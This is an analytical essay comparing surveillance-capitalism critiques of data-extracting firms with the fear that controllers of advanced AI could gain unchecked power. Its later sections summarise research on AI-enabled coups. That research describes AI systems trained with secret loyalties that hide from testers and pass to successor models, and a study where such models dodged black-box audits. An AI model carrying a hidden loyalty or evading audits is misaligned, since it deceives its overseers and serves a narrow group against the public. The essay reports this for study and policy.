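# Surveillance capitalism and the power of AI developers: whether two criticisms describe one danger

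## The two criticisms and the question between them

In *Big other*, Shoshana Zuboff (2015) gave the name surveillance capitalism to an economic order in which companies take records of human experience as free raw material and sell predictions of behaviour. She criticises Google, Facebook and the many firms that copied them. A second criticism, of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, comes mostly from researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. They argue that whoever controls those systems could gain power that nobody else can check or reverse. Some companies are targets of both criticisms, but the two groups of critics mostly work separately, and in 2023 they quarrelled in public.

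### The charge against data-extracting companies

Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, built her 2015 paper around two articles by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian had listed four things a company can do once computers record every transaction: extract and analyse the data, write new kinds of contract that depend on close monitoring, personalise its services, and continually experiment on its users. He considered these improvements in business, but Zuboff saw in them a form of capitalism that "aims to predict and modify human behavior as a means to produce revenue". She wrote that Google is to this system what General Motors was to the managerial capitalism of the twentieth century. She thought that Facebook worked in the same way, and that most online start-ups had adopted the model by default. She also argued that companies had chosen this model and that it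 did not follow from the technology.

An essay in a German newspaper followed in 2016 and a long book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in 2019, as the interview *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019) recounts. The book argued that more was at stake than the earlier work had. Ella Hafermalz, a management scholar who reviewed it, took its subject to be free will and what Zuboff calls the "right to the future tense", roughly a person's claim to decide what they will do next.

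### The worry about companies that control advanced AI

Understanding the second criticism requires a few technical terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a developer adjusts the parameters using large amounts of text, images or other data until the model performs well. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, and researchers measure training compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable machines. Others keep the parameters private and sell access. Selling access gives a developer continuing power over its customers, because it can change the terms or cut a customer off,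 whereas it cannot recall copies of parameters it has published.

The worry is chiefly about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work that now needs skilled people and that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing problems, gives one of the fuller accounts of this worry. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The guide's examples are the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade those people, or at least avoid appalling them. A small group with a large enough AI workforce would not need their cooperation to run a business or, in the extreme case, to stage a coup.

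Power concentration here means that a few people can make important decisions without effective checks. Lock-in is a situation so well protected that its opponents can no longer change it, perhaps for a very long time. 80,000 Hours expects power concentration to lead towards lock-in, since people who had gained power through AI could use the same AI to keep it.

The guide acknowledges that power is already unevenly spread, and puts the combined wealth of the three richest men at about $1 trillion. But it notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, so the outcome it warns about would be a break with the present rather than a continuation of it. It also accepts that competition could keep strong models in many hands, or that AI progress could be too gradual for one developer to pull far ahead.

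The two criticisms therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. Zuboff describes a business that already exists, and a sceptic can check her account against what Google and Facebook collect, sell and manage to influence. The worry about transformative AI is a conditional forecast, so a sceptic can test some of its premises now, such as how far ahead the leading developers are, but not its conclusion.

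### The two camps

Writers on AI policy often sort the people involved into two camps. The ethics camp consists of researchers and campaigners who concentrate on present harms, rights and corporate power, while the safety camp concentrates on catastrophic risks from highly capable AI. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, places Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, in the safety camp, and lists Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru among those who work on ethics. The essay calls the safety people "doomsayers" and the ethics people "reformers", and sides with the reformers. It also adds a useful third group, people who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China, some of whom stand to make money from it.

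Zuboff's complaint is closest to those of the ethics camp. The AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". The power that ethics researchers have in mind is often quite ordinary, and can be exercised without seizing a government or using sophisticated software. *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, an essay from spring 2023, describes a case from a Human Rights Watch report on automated welfare decisions in Europe. An algorithm that determined food benefits in France made errors in at least 60,000 cases. One woman's case manager agreed that a bug had cost her money but had no authority to give it back.

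Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers and classed 95.4 per cent of those they could read in full as disengaged from the other field. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, and 59 seriously tried to join the two sets of concerns. Only about 1.5 per cent of ethics papers were openly hostile, though this was more than four times the rate among safety papers. A language model did the scoring. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own. The 95.4 per cent figure is better evidence of specialisation than of hostility, because a paper on a narrow technical fault has little reason to discuss the other field.

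*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Yet 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers counted as "mixed", more than the purely safety and purely ethics authors combined. Roytburg and Miller classified people by the keywords in their papers, and a single paper with a word from each list was enough to make its author mixed, so the share who do serious work on both sides must be smaller. The labels are therefore rough, and they describe bodies of work better than people.

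### The quarrel of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and they also asked for new regulators, liability for harm and tracking of large pools of compute. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. Much of it concerns machines that might outnumber and outsmart people, but one sentence says that choices about building them "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

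Among the works in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the environmental costs and built-in biases of large language models. "Stochastic parrots" is a derisive term for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. They responded on 31 March through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are real and present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including the marking of synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they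 rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds", which they called fearmongering and hype. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In place of the imagined harms, the four listed others that bear directly on the comparison with Zuboff. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list: exploited workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a handful of entities, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. The last item is close to the letter's own line about unelected tech leaders. Both sides objected to a few companies deciding for everyone. They disagreed about whether to argue from future machines or from the present conduct of firms, and they distrusted each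 other's motives. The Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 had been the foundation of Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* includes a related complaint from Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director. She said the signatories had missed that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market.

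Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence in which the signatories ask the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had not signed the March letter, which he thought lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed the statement, but none from Meta did, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

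To many in the ethics camp, this looked like advertising. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The suspicion has some basis, because a company that warns of its product's terrible power also praises the product, and the May statement, unlike the March letter, made no specific demands of the companies. But the suspicion explains less well why Hinton, Bengio and many other academics signed, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the comparison of 3,555 papers. The organisers also did not dismiss present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

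Some people declined to take sides. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement on AI harms in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, wrote in support that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. A writer from the safety camp went further in Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, urging the camps to unite against the technology industry's lobbyists. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the March 2023 letter, has also changed its language. In March 2026 it introduced a new declaration with a warning about "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", a phrase that would fit in an AI Now report.

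### The companies

In 2025, the AI Now Institute listed the leading AI companies as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta, the parent of Facebook and Instagram, grew through advertising, and Zuboff was writing about both before either sold a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic began as AI laboratories, with no search engine or social network, but they depend on older firms for backing. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

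Meta shows how far one company can now fit both descriptions. Its apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue rose 26 per cent to $64.6 billion, according to Veiga's Associated Press report, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reported that the number of advertisements and the price per advertisement were still rising. In its results for the same quarter, Meta (2026) also announced Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". Muse, a personal AI agent launched in August, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October. That is equal to about 0.3 per cent of the apps' daily users, so for now Meta's reach comes almost entirely from its older business.

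During the quarter, American states also showed that they could still force a very large company to pay and to change a product. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 of them over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, and to new limits on children's accounts. According to Veiga's figures, Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement and still made a profit of $9.86 billion in those three months.

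The two criticisms overlap only partly. A data broker, which collects and sells personal data, often to buyers unknown to the people described, can do everything Zuboff objects to without training a frontier model. A laboratory that never sold an advertisement could still worry 80,000 Hours if it alone held the strongest AI. The boundary between the criticisms is also moving. AI Now's 2025 report alleges that OpenAI's agents, programs that browse the web and fill in forms for a user, collect personal data and request invasive permissions.

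### One danger or one target

Critics of data extraction and critics of AI developers may object to the same companies for different reasons, so a remedy that satisfies one group may not satisfy the other. If Google's power over people comes from what it knows about them, limits on personal data should weaken it. If a frontier developer's power comes from compute and from machines that replace skilled workers, the same limits might barely affect it. A harm can also be serious without being permanent, since a company that exploits its users for twenty years may still lose to a competitor or a court. The question is whether the two criticisms share a cause, a route to power and an irreversible outcome, or are only aimed at the same companies.

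## How data extraction is said to produce power

Zuboff (2019) argues in *New Labor Forum* that companies that began by recording what people did online came under commercial pressure to influence what they would do next. In her account, a company records more about people than its service needs. It uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples, to turn the extra records into predictions of behaviour, which it sells to other businesses. Rivals compete on accuracy, so each wants more data, and then more varied and intimate data. Eventually they try to intervene in behaviour, because a company can predict an outcome most reliably when it helps to bring it about.

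### One search query

Suppose a woman types "knee pain after running" into a search engine on her phone. To answer her, the company needs her query, her language and perhaps her rough location. Its computers can also record the time, the model of her phone, the results she opened, how quickly she returned from each one and what she typed next. Some of these records help improve the search engine. If most people leave a page within seconds, it was probably a poor answer. Zuboff does not object to this use. She calls it the behavioural value reinvestment cycle, because users get the value of their data back as better results.

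Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data left over once a company has what it needs to provide and improve its service. Whether data count as surplus depends more on how the company uses them than on what kind of data they are, since the record of one click can both help rank results and help sell an advertisement.

A model then uses millions of earlier searches to estimate how likely the woman is to click on each advertisement the company could show her. If a maker of knee braces will pay $2 for a click and the estimated chance of a click is 1 in 100, showing its advertisement is worth 2 cents on average. If a physiotherapist will pay only $1 but the estimated chance is 3 in 100, showing that advertisement is worth 3 cents. The company therefore earns more by showing the lower bidder's advertisement, but only if the estimates are right, so accurate estimates are worth money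 to it.

The company's customers are the advertisers. In Zuboff's account, the product is the prediction, and the woman is a source of raw material. Zuboff calls the trade in such predictions a behavioural futures market. She describes users as "neither buyers nor sellers nor products", which contradicts the common saying that people who do not pay for a service are the product.

A search engine can sell the space beside its results without giving advertisers a user's search history. But many websites sell advertising space through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that sends details about the visitor to potential bidders while the page loads. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, cites an estimate by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that these auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376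 times. An industry body's list of nearly 400 categories for describing people includes "Panic/Anxiety Disorders" and "Incest/Abuse Support".

If two companies sell predictions about runners with sore knees, the one with more records has an advantage. Zuboff calls the resulting pressure to collect data the extraction imperative. When volume alone is no longer enough, companies also face a prediction imperative, which is pressure to collect new kinds of data. Some of this data comes from the physical world, such as a watch's record of whether someone has stopped running. Some is more intimate, such as voice, face and posture, from which companies try to infer mood or personality. One of Zuboff's examples is Amazon, which agreed to put its Echo speakers in nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort and, by 2018, had made deals with house builders to install its devices in ceilings.

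The last step is intervention, and Zuboff calls the gains from it economies of action. One of her examples, which would suit the runner, is an app that shows a "buy" button just as endorphins rise at the end of a run. Others are the game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for visitors, and a lender or insurer that shuts down a car's engine when a payment is late. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain described his ambitions to her more modestly: "Even if it's just five percent of people". These cases differ a good deal, since a remote switch in a car works whether or not anyone has predicted the driver's behaviour, while a well-timed button may have no effect.

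The charge that data extraction gives companies power over behaviour depends on this last step, which advertising revenue cannot establish. Advertisers might pay a company well for accurately predicting who is about to buy a knee brace, even if the advertisements change nobody's behaviour. Separating influence from accurate prediction requires an experiment that compares people who saw a message with similar people who did not.

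### Google after 2000

Zuboff's main historical evidence is Google's turn to targeted advertising. As she tells it, the young company had many users, little income and a store of search logs that it treated as waste. When the dot-com crash frightened its investors, Google began to use the logs to match advertisements to searches. Its revenue then rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

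Google's *Form S-1*, filed in 2004 before the company sold shares to the public, confirms that net revenues grew from $19.1 million in 2000 to $86.4 million in 2001, $347.8 million in 2002 and $961.9 million in 2003. Advertising brought in 77 per cent of net revenues in 2001 and 95 per cent in 2003, and Publishers Weekly (2005) put the share for 2004 at 99 per cent. The $3.2 billion overstates what Google kept, because it includes advertising fees that the company passed on to partner websites. The figures in the filing exclude those fees.

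It is harder to show that behavioural surplus caused the growth. Google introduced its first advertising programme in early 2000, before the crisis year in Zuboff's story, and matched the advertisements to the words of the current search. An advertiser can put knee braces beside a search for knee pain without knowing anything about the person's past. Google also made a profit of $7 million in 2001, although Zuboff describes it in that year as a start-up with users "but no revenue". Google credited the profit to AdWords, a self-service programme that at first charged advertisers each time Google displayed their advertisements.

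In early 2002 AdWords began to charge only for clicks, so Google could make money directly from predicting clicks well. The filing lists click rates among the main influences on the success of the advertising business. This supports Zuboff's claim that Google had found a commercial use for records of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that personal profiles made the company rich. She cites a patent application in which Google described how to infer details that users had deliberately withheld, but it dates from 2003, and Google's revenue had already passed $300 million in 2002. A patent application also shows what a company was considering, and may be little evidence of what it did.

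Her evidence that Google kept quiet about its methods is better. She quotes Douglas Edwards, a former executive, who recalled that the co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot". Page even questioned a screen in Google's lobby that showed live searches. He seems to have expected people to object if they understood what the company was collecting.

In Zuboff's account, Sheryl Sandberg then brought the model from Google to Facebook. Sandberg left her job as Google's head of online advertising in 2008 to become Mark Zuckerberg's deputy, and The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* notes that Zuboff calls her the "Typhoid Mary" of surveillance capitalism. A year later, Facebook changed its privacy policy to make more of its users' information public. Zuckerberg explained that the company had decided what the social norms now were, "and we just went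 for it".

### Instrumentarian power

A company can know a great deal about people without having power over them. Zuboff connects knowledge to power partly through an argument about what she calls decision rights. People used to decide what to disclose and to whom. A company that takes their data without asking makes those decisions for them, so in her view privacy has moved from many people to a few companies rather than disappeared. This argument would hold even if targeted advertising persuaded hardly anyone.

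The more ambitious part of Shoshana Zuboff's argument concerns instrumentarian power, her term for the ability to shape behaviour through networked devices for someone else's profit. She traces the outlook behind it to B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who wanted to explain what people do without referring to their thoughts or feelings. A company with this kind of power does not care what its users believe, as long as they click, buy or go where another business has paid to send them.

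Zuboff insists that the power of surveillance capitalism is not totalitarian. Totalitarian rulers pursued a political project, used violence and wanted to possess people from the inside. Surveillance capitalists pursue profit, work by modifying behaviour and have "no interest in murder or the reformation of our souls". Critics often compare them to Orwell's Big Brother, but she thinks this makes the new power harder to resist, because people look for terror and ideology and don't recognise the power in a convenient device such as a thermostat. A headline on her newer essay, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), refers to "totalitarians-for-profit", but newspapers often write their own headlines, so this is weak evidence that she has given up the distinction.

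She also asks why companies can keep doing what surveys show most people reject. Part of her answer is that they don't depend on the public the way manufacturers like Henry Ford did. Ford, who paid his workers five dollars a day, needed people as employees and as customers. Google's paying customers are mostly other businesses, but it still needs people to search because their searches supply its data. The owners of the AI workforce that 80,000 Hours describes, by contrast, might need nothing more from the public.

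### Four stages and the case for abolition

In 2022 Zuboff presented this mechanism as a history of institutions, dividing two decades of surveillance capitalism into four stages, each of which makes the next possible. At every stage companies adopt a new kind of business operation, acquire some authority that she thinks belongs to democratic governments, and do new harm to society.

| Stage | Business operation | Authority that companies gain | Harm to society |
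|---|---|---|---|
| Commodification of behaviour | Secret collection of personal data on a huge scale | Deciding who may know what about people | Loss of privacy, and confusion about what is true |
| Concentration of knowledge | Control over the means of computing knowledge from data, including AI | Authority over knowledge itself | A widening gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows |
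| Remote actuation | Triggering behaviour from a distance | Governing how individuals and groups behave | An artificially constructed picture of reality |
| Systemic dominance | Control of digital infrastructure on which others depend | Setting terms for governments | Weaker ties between people |

Her example of remote actuation is Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign. For systemic dominance she uses the Covid-19 pandemic, when Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps could work on nearly all the world's smartphones and governments had to adapt. This exercise of private power fits her theory awkwardly. The two companies insisted on a design that gave health authorities less personal data than some wanted. They could do so because they controlled the phones' operating systems, and they did not need to predict anyone's behaviour.

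Zuboff bases her case for abolition on the order of the stages. Lawmakers treat lost privacy, disinformation and the control of AI as separate crises, each with its own specialists. Zuboff considers this a category error because she thinks they all grow out of the secret collection of data in the first stage. If she is right, a law against disinformation would leave its source in place. She wants to abolish this secret collection but does not propose to abolish search engines or machine learning.

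Europe's privacy laws are among the strictest in the world, yet the average European's data still go out to bidders 376 times a day. Zuboff concludes that regulation can soften such practices but cannot end them. The American figure is 747, so a regulator might conclude instead that the law had halved the problem, although other differences between the two markets may explain part of the gap. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a smaller trade is tolerable. Zuboff thinks it is not, and the summary of her 2026 essay compares the trade with child labour and slavery. But child labour was regulated well before it was abolished. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned the youngest children from most textile mills but only limited the hours of older ones.

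In December 2025 Zuboff told the Spanish newspaper El País that AI is a continuation of surveillance capitalism, and again called for abolition, not only regulation. The claim follows from her 2022 paper, which treats dominance in AI as part of the concentration of knowledge. She cites a 2016 Facebook document about an internal system that took in trillions of data points a day and made more than six million predictions a second. Meta and Google were therefore using AI in their advertising businesses years before either company had a chatbot.

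Zuboff's theory fits less well when an AI developer charges customers for a model that writes software. Her complaint about taking data without permission still applies, because much of the training text came from people the developer never asked. The later steps in her theory do not apply, because a language model predicts which words should come next and the user pays for the result, whereas an advertising model predicts whether a particular person will click and the company sells that forecast to someone else. If such a developer gains dangerous power, it will probably be for reasons other than those she gives for Google. Her theory would fit better if the developer began to use its customers' conversations to sell advertising.

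Zuboff has announced a book on AI, but it is not yet out. Profile Books lists an untitled book by her for 18 March 2027. This may be a different book, because its description concerns surveillance capitalism and democracy and does not mention AI.

### Ordinary capitalism

Some of Zuboff's critics share her dislike of these companies but think she has misunderstood them. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, reviewed her book at length. The review's title, *Capitalism's New Clothes* (Morozov, 2019), reflects his view that surveillance capitalism is less new than she supposes. According to a Spanish summary by cristobalrn (2021), Morozov finds three theses in the book. One is a modest description of how Google and Facebook fight over data at their users' expense. Another is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with imperatives of its own. The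 third is the circular claim that surveillance capitalists extract data because surveillance capitalism requires it. Morozov accuses Zuboff of falling back on this claim whenever she runs out of evidence that surveillance capitalism is dominant.

Morozov has a simpler explanation. Technology companies, like other companies, seek long-term profit by trying to outgrow competitors, push costs onto others and use political influence. They extract data where it helps. Amazon uses what it learns from Kindle readers both to recommend books and to sell advertising, so it falls on both sides of Zuboff's distinction between improving a service and exploiting a surplus. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding it, and he thinks they were paying for it to beat its competitors and that data had little to do with it.

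He also pointed out in 2019 that a theory built on profit could easily accommodate a shift from personalised advertising to cloud computing or AI. That now looks like a good observation, since several of the companies Zuboff wrote about have invested heavily in both. If he is right, advertising companies and AI laboratories resemble each other because both seek profit and market power, and a ban on behavioural surplus would mostly lead them to pursue those goals in other ways. He worries too that a theory centred on consumers distracts from Amazon's warehouse workers and from the people whose writing Google indexes without payment.

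Morozov's explanation, the search for profit, applies to almost every business. It drove the owners of nineteenth-century mills and also the makers of bicycles, so a reformer deciding what to forbid has to look at what each business does. Zuboff does not deny that the familiar laws of capitalism still operate, but she adds a mechanism by which some companies make money. That mechanism is mostly well documented at Google and Facebook. Her larger claim, that it has taken over capitalism as a whole, remains an assertion. She may overreach partly out of habit. Lucas shows in *The Surveillance Business* that an earlier book of hers drew on Alfred Chandler, a historian of the large corporation, and already told economic history as a series of new business models.

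### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two media scholars, think Zuboff's history is too short. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that companies now treat human life as a resource to appropriate, much as colonial powers treated land, minerals and labour. Colonial plunder came before industrial capitalism and helped to pay for it. Couldry and Mejias suspect that data extraction is likewise making possible a new economic order whose final form is not yet clear. Their account covers employers who monitor workers, logistics firms and Chinese platforms, whether or not they sell targeted advertising.

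Zuboff also compares data extraction to colonialism, describing Google's discovery as an act of "digital dispossession" and writing that "we are the native peoples now". But her "we" includes wealthy users in the countries that did the colonising. Couldry and Mejias pay more attention to who gains and who loses. Morozov complains that consumers in Zuboff's theory all seem to suffer alike, whatever their class, race or country.

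The obvious objection to the comparison with colonialism is that colonisers killed and enslaved people and deprived them of their land, while a company that copies a search record deprives the searcher only of control over who knows about it. Couldry and Mejias accept that the violence is different and say they are comparing the function of colonialism, which was to seize resources on an enormous scale. This is a fair defence, but it means the comparison explains less. It can show that companies took something without a right to it. Couldry and Mejias still need a mechanism like Zuboff's to show how the data give companies power over the people concerned.

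### Monopoly

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, wrote a short book in reply to Zuboff called *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*. He shares her alarm about large technology companies but thinks she believes too much of their advertising. In his summary of the book for Boing Boing (2020), he rejects the idea that the companies have used data to build a "mind-control ray". On the podcast Machines Like Us, he said, "The weapon they have is not an influence machine. I think it's a monopoly."

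Doctorow describes several ways in which a monopoly gives a company power without any skill at persuasion. If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they rarely look elsewhere. When four or five companies make up an industry, they can easily agree on the policies they want, and they have the money to lobby for them. They also employ most of the people who understand the industry well enough to regulate it. Another source of power is lock-in, which for Doctorow means that customers cannot easily leave or alter a product, not that a political order becomes permanent. Apple alone decides which apps can run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected people's privacy from the state.

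Doctorow's remedy is to break up monopolies and give people control of their own devices. His account also applies to AI developers with little adjustment, since a company could dominate the market for AI models without knowing anything about its users. But he has not joined those who fear the technology itself. Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, says Doctorow wants people to be angry about tech monopoly "but not blindly terrified of AI".

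The "mind-control ray" is partly a caricature. Zuboff does write of guaranteed outcomes and automating people, but the drugstore's data scientist hoped to sway one customer in twenty. That would be worth a lot to a large retailer without amounting to mind control. Doctorow himself warns that companies' files on people could help someone compromise and neutralise political opponents, a danger that exists however badly the advertising works. *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Schneier, 2020), a security expert's response to the dispute, concludes that surveillance and monopoly both matter.

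Zuboff's best reply is that competition would not stop companies from collecting data, and might make them collect more. Ten firms that sell predictions have the same reasons to gather data as two. She cites Princeton researchers who found by 2017 that news websites carried more tracking code than sites in any other industry they studied, and few newspapers are monopolies. Doctorow could answer that publishers had little choice, because Google and Facebook had set the terms on which websites could earn advertising money. Even so, breaking up the two companies would not by itself give a struggling newspaper a reason to stop tracking its readers.

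## How control of advanced AI is said to produce power

Unlike Zuboff's argument, which starts from data, the argument about advanced AI starts from labour. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI workers could remove leaders' need for other people's cooperation, even in a stable democracy. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to extreme power concentration, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

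### Why rulers need other people

A dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to pay for both. Because all of them can refuse to help, Forethought's researchers think power is spread through society to some extent even under a dictatorship.

The history of coups complicates this premise. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain to interviewer Daniel Filan how so few people can succeed. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, each unit concludes that the others have accepted it, and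 a small force can win even if most soldiers preferred the old government.

Plotters may need few active helpers, but they need everyone else to stand aside and then keep working. Davidson recalled a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could remove both obstacles. A machine built to obey one person would do so regardless of which side the rest of the army took, and AI workers could replace civilians who stopped cooperating.

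### Counting the workers

The case depends on one project being able to run a very large number of AI workers. Forethought's researchers estimate how many a leading company could afford by 2030 if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The description of their diagram gives 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 hours the average American worker works. Together they would be equivalent to about 5 to 50 billion human workers, and the upper figure is about six times the number of people alive.

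A footnote in the same report gives a far wider range, 5 million to 50 billion workers, which fits the researchers' other figures better. They assume that a copy thinking at human speed needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Ten billion copies at the lower figure would use 10²³ operations a second. At the higher figure, the same computers could run only 1 million copies, equivalent to 5 million workers after the adjustment for hours.

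Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from how much compute it takes to match a human brain, and the longer hours matter little by comparison. The estimate also assumes that a company can buy that much compute by 2030 and spare it to run workers. The number of copies doesn't measure what they would achieve, because extra workers don't help a project that is waiting for a factory or a test result.

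Forethought expects such a workforce to bring more labour to military research, cyberattack and planning than the whole world does today, "by orders of magnitude". The world has about 20 million full-time research and development workers, spread over every field. Fifty billion AI workers would be 2,500 times that number. Five million would be only a quarter of it, though still more than three times Amazon's workforce. At that low end, the claim would hold only if AI workers were also much more skilled than people, which the researchers expect.

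The calculation covers only mental work. Replacing soldiers and factory workers would also require robots. The researchers cite a rough estimate by Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. They acknowledge that robots must improve significantly before they can match people at every task.

### Loyalty and access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors for a coup: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. Loyalty here means developers have trained a system to obey a person or advance that person's interests.

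An openly loyal workforce requires AI good enough to replace an institution's staff, and a leader with enough authority to decide whom it obeys. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country at odds with a rival rushes to buy military robots. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that he could not be confident that the letter of American law forbids a robot army that obeys the president alone, although he thinks the Constitution clearly intends to forbid it. He also thinks that controlling 10 per cent of the army would be enough for a leader if the other robots did nothing in a crisis.

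The same change could happen more quietly in a civil service. Officials can delay or refuse an order they consider illegitimate, or tell a journalist about it, and a leader who replaced them with obedient software would remove that check. Governments also have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every political opponent for minor offences and prosecute only them. This would require detailed personal records, so the data that worry Zuboff would be useful to such a government.

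A company head cannot openly ask an army to buy robots that obey the company, but could get round this by training an AI system to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The company head would need control over the system's training, a way to hide the loyalty from testers, and customers who used the system for something important. The danger increases once AI systems design their own successors, because a secret loyalty could then pass to later systems without anyone else knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, which regulators, customers and the public can at least see and oppose.

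Exclusive access means a small group has the strongest AI capabilities while everyone else has weaker ones or none. By default, a company has exclusive access to a new model until it releases it, whereas a president would have to intervene in the company's work to get it. Exclusive access matters only if the restricted model is much better than what other people can use. Davidson finds it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough for a coup on its own. It might be enough if the AI could design decisive new weapons for a few automated factories to build, but that assumes a great deal about what AI can invent. The more obvious use is to get advice on how to put loyal systems in place.

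Each of these conditions can help bring about the others. If a frontier developer replaced its engineers with AI systems that obeyed the chief executive, those systems could build a hidden loyalty into the next model with no human colleague to object. Exclusive access would make the loyalty harder to find, since outsiders would test the model with weaker tools. A secretly loyal model could also work well for the person it served and badly for everyone else. That person would then have exclusive access in practice, even if everyone used the same product.

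### What exists today

Researchers have demonstrated a limited form of secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained small open-weight models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. They found that checks of the training data exposed the tampering better than outside tests of the finished models. A loyalty that could help someone seize a government would have to be much more flexible. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to serve the person or group it is loyal to.

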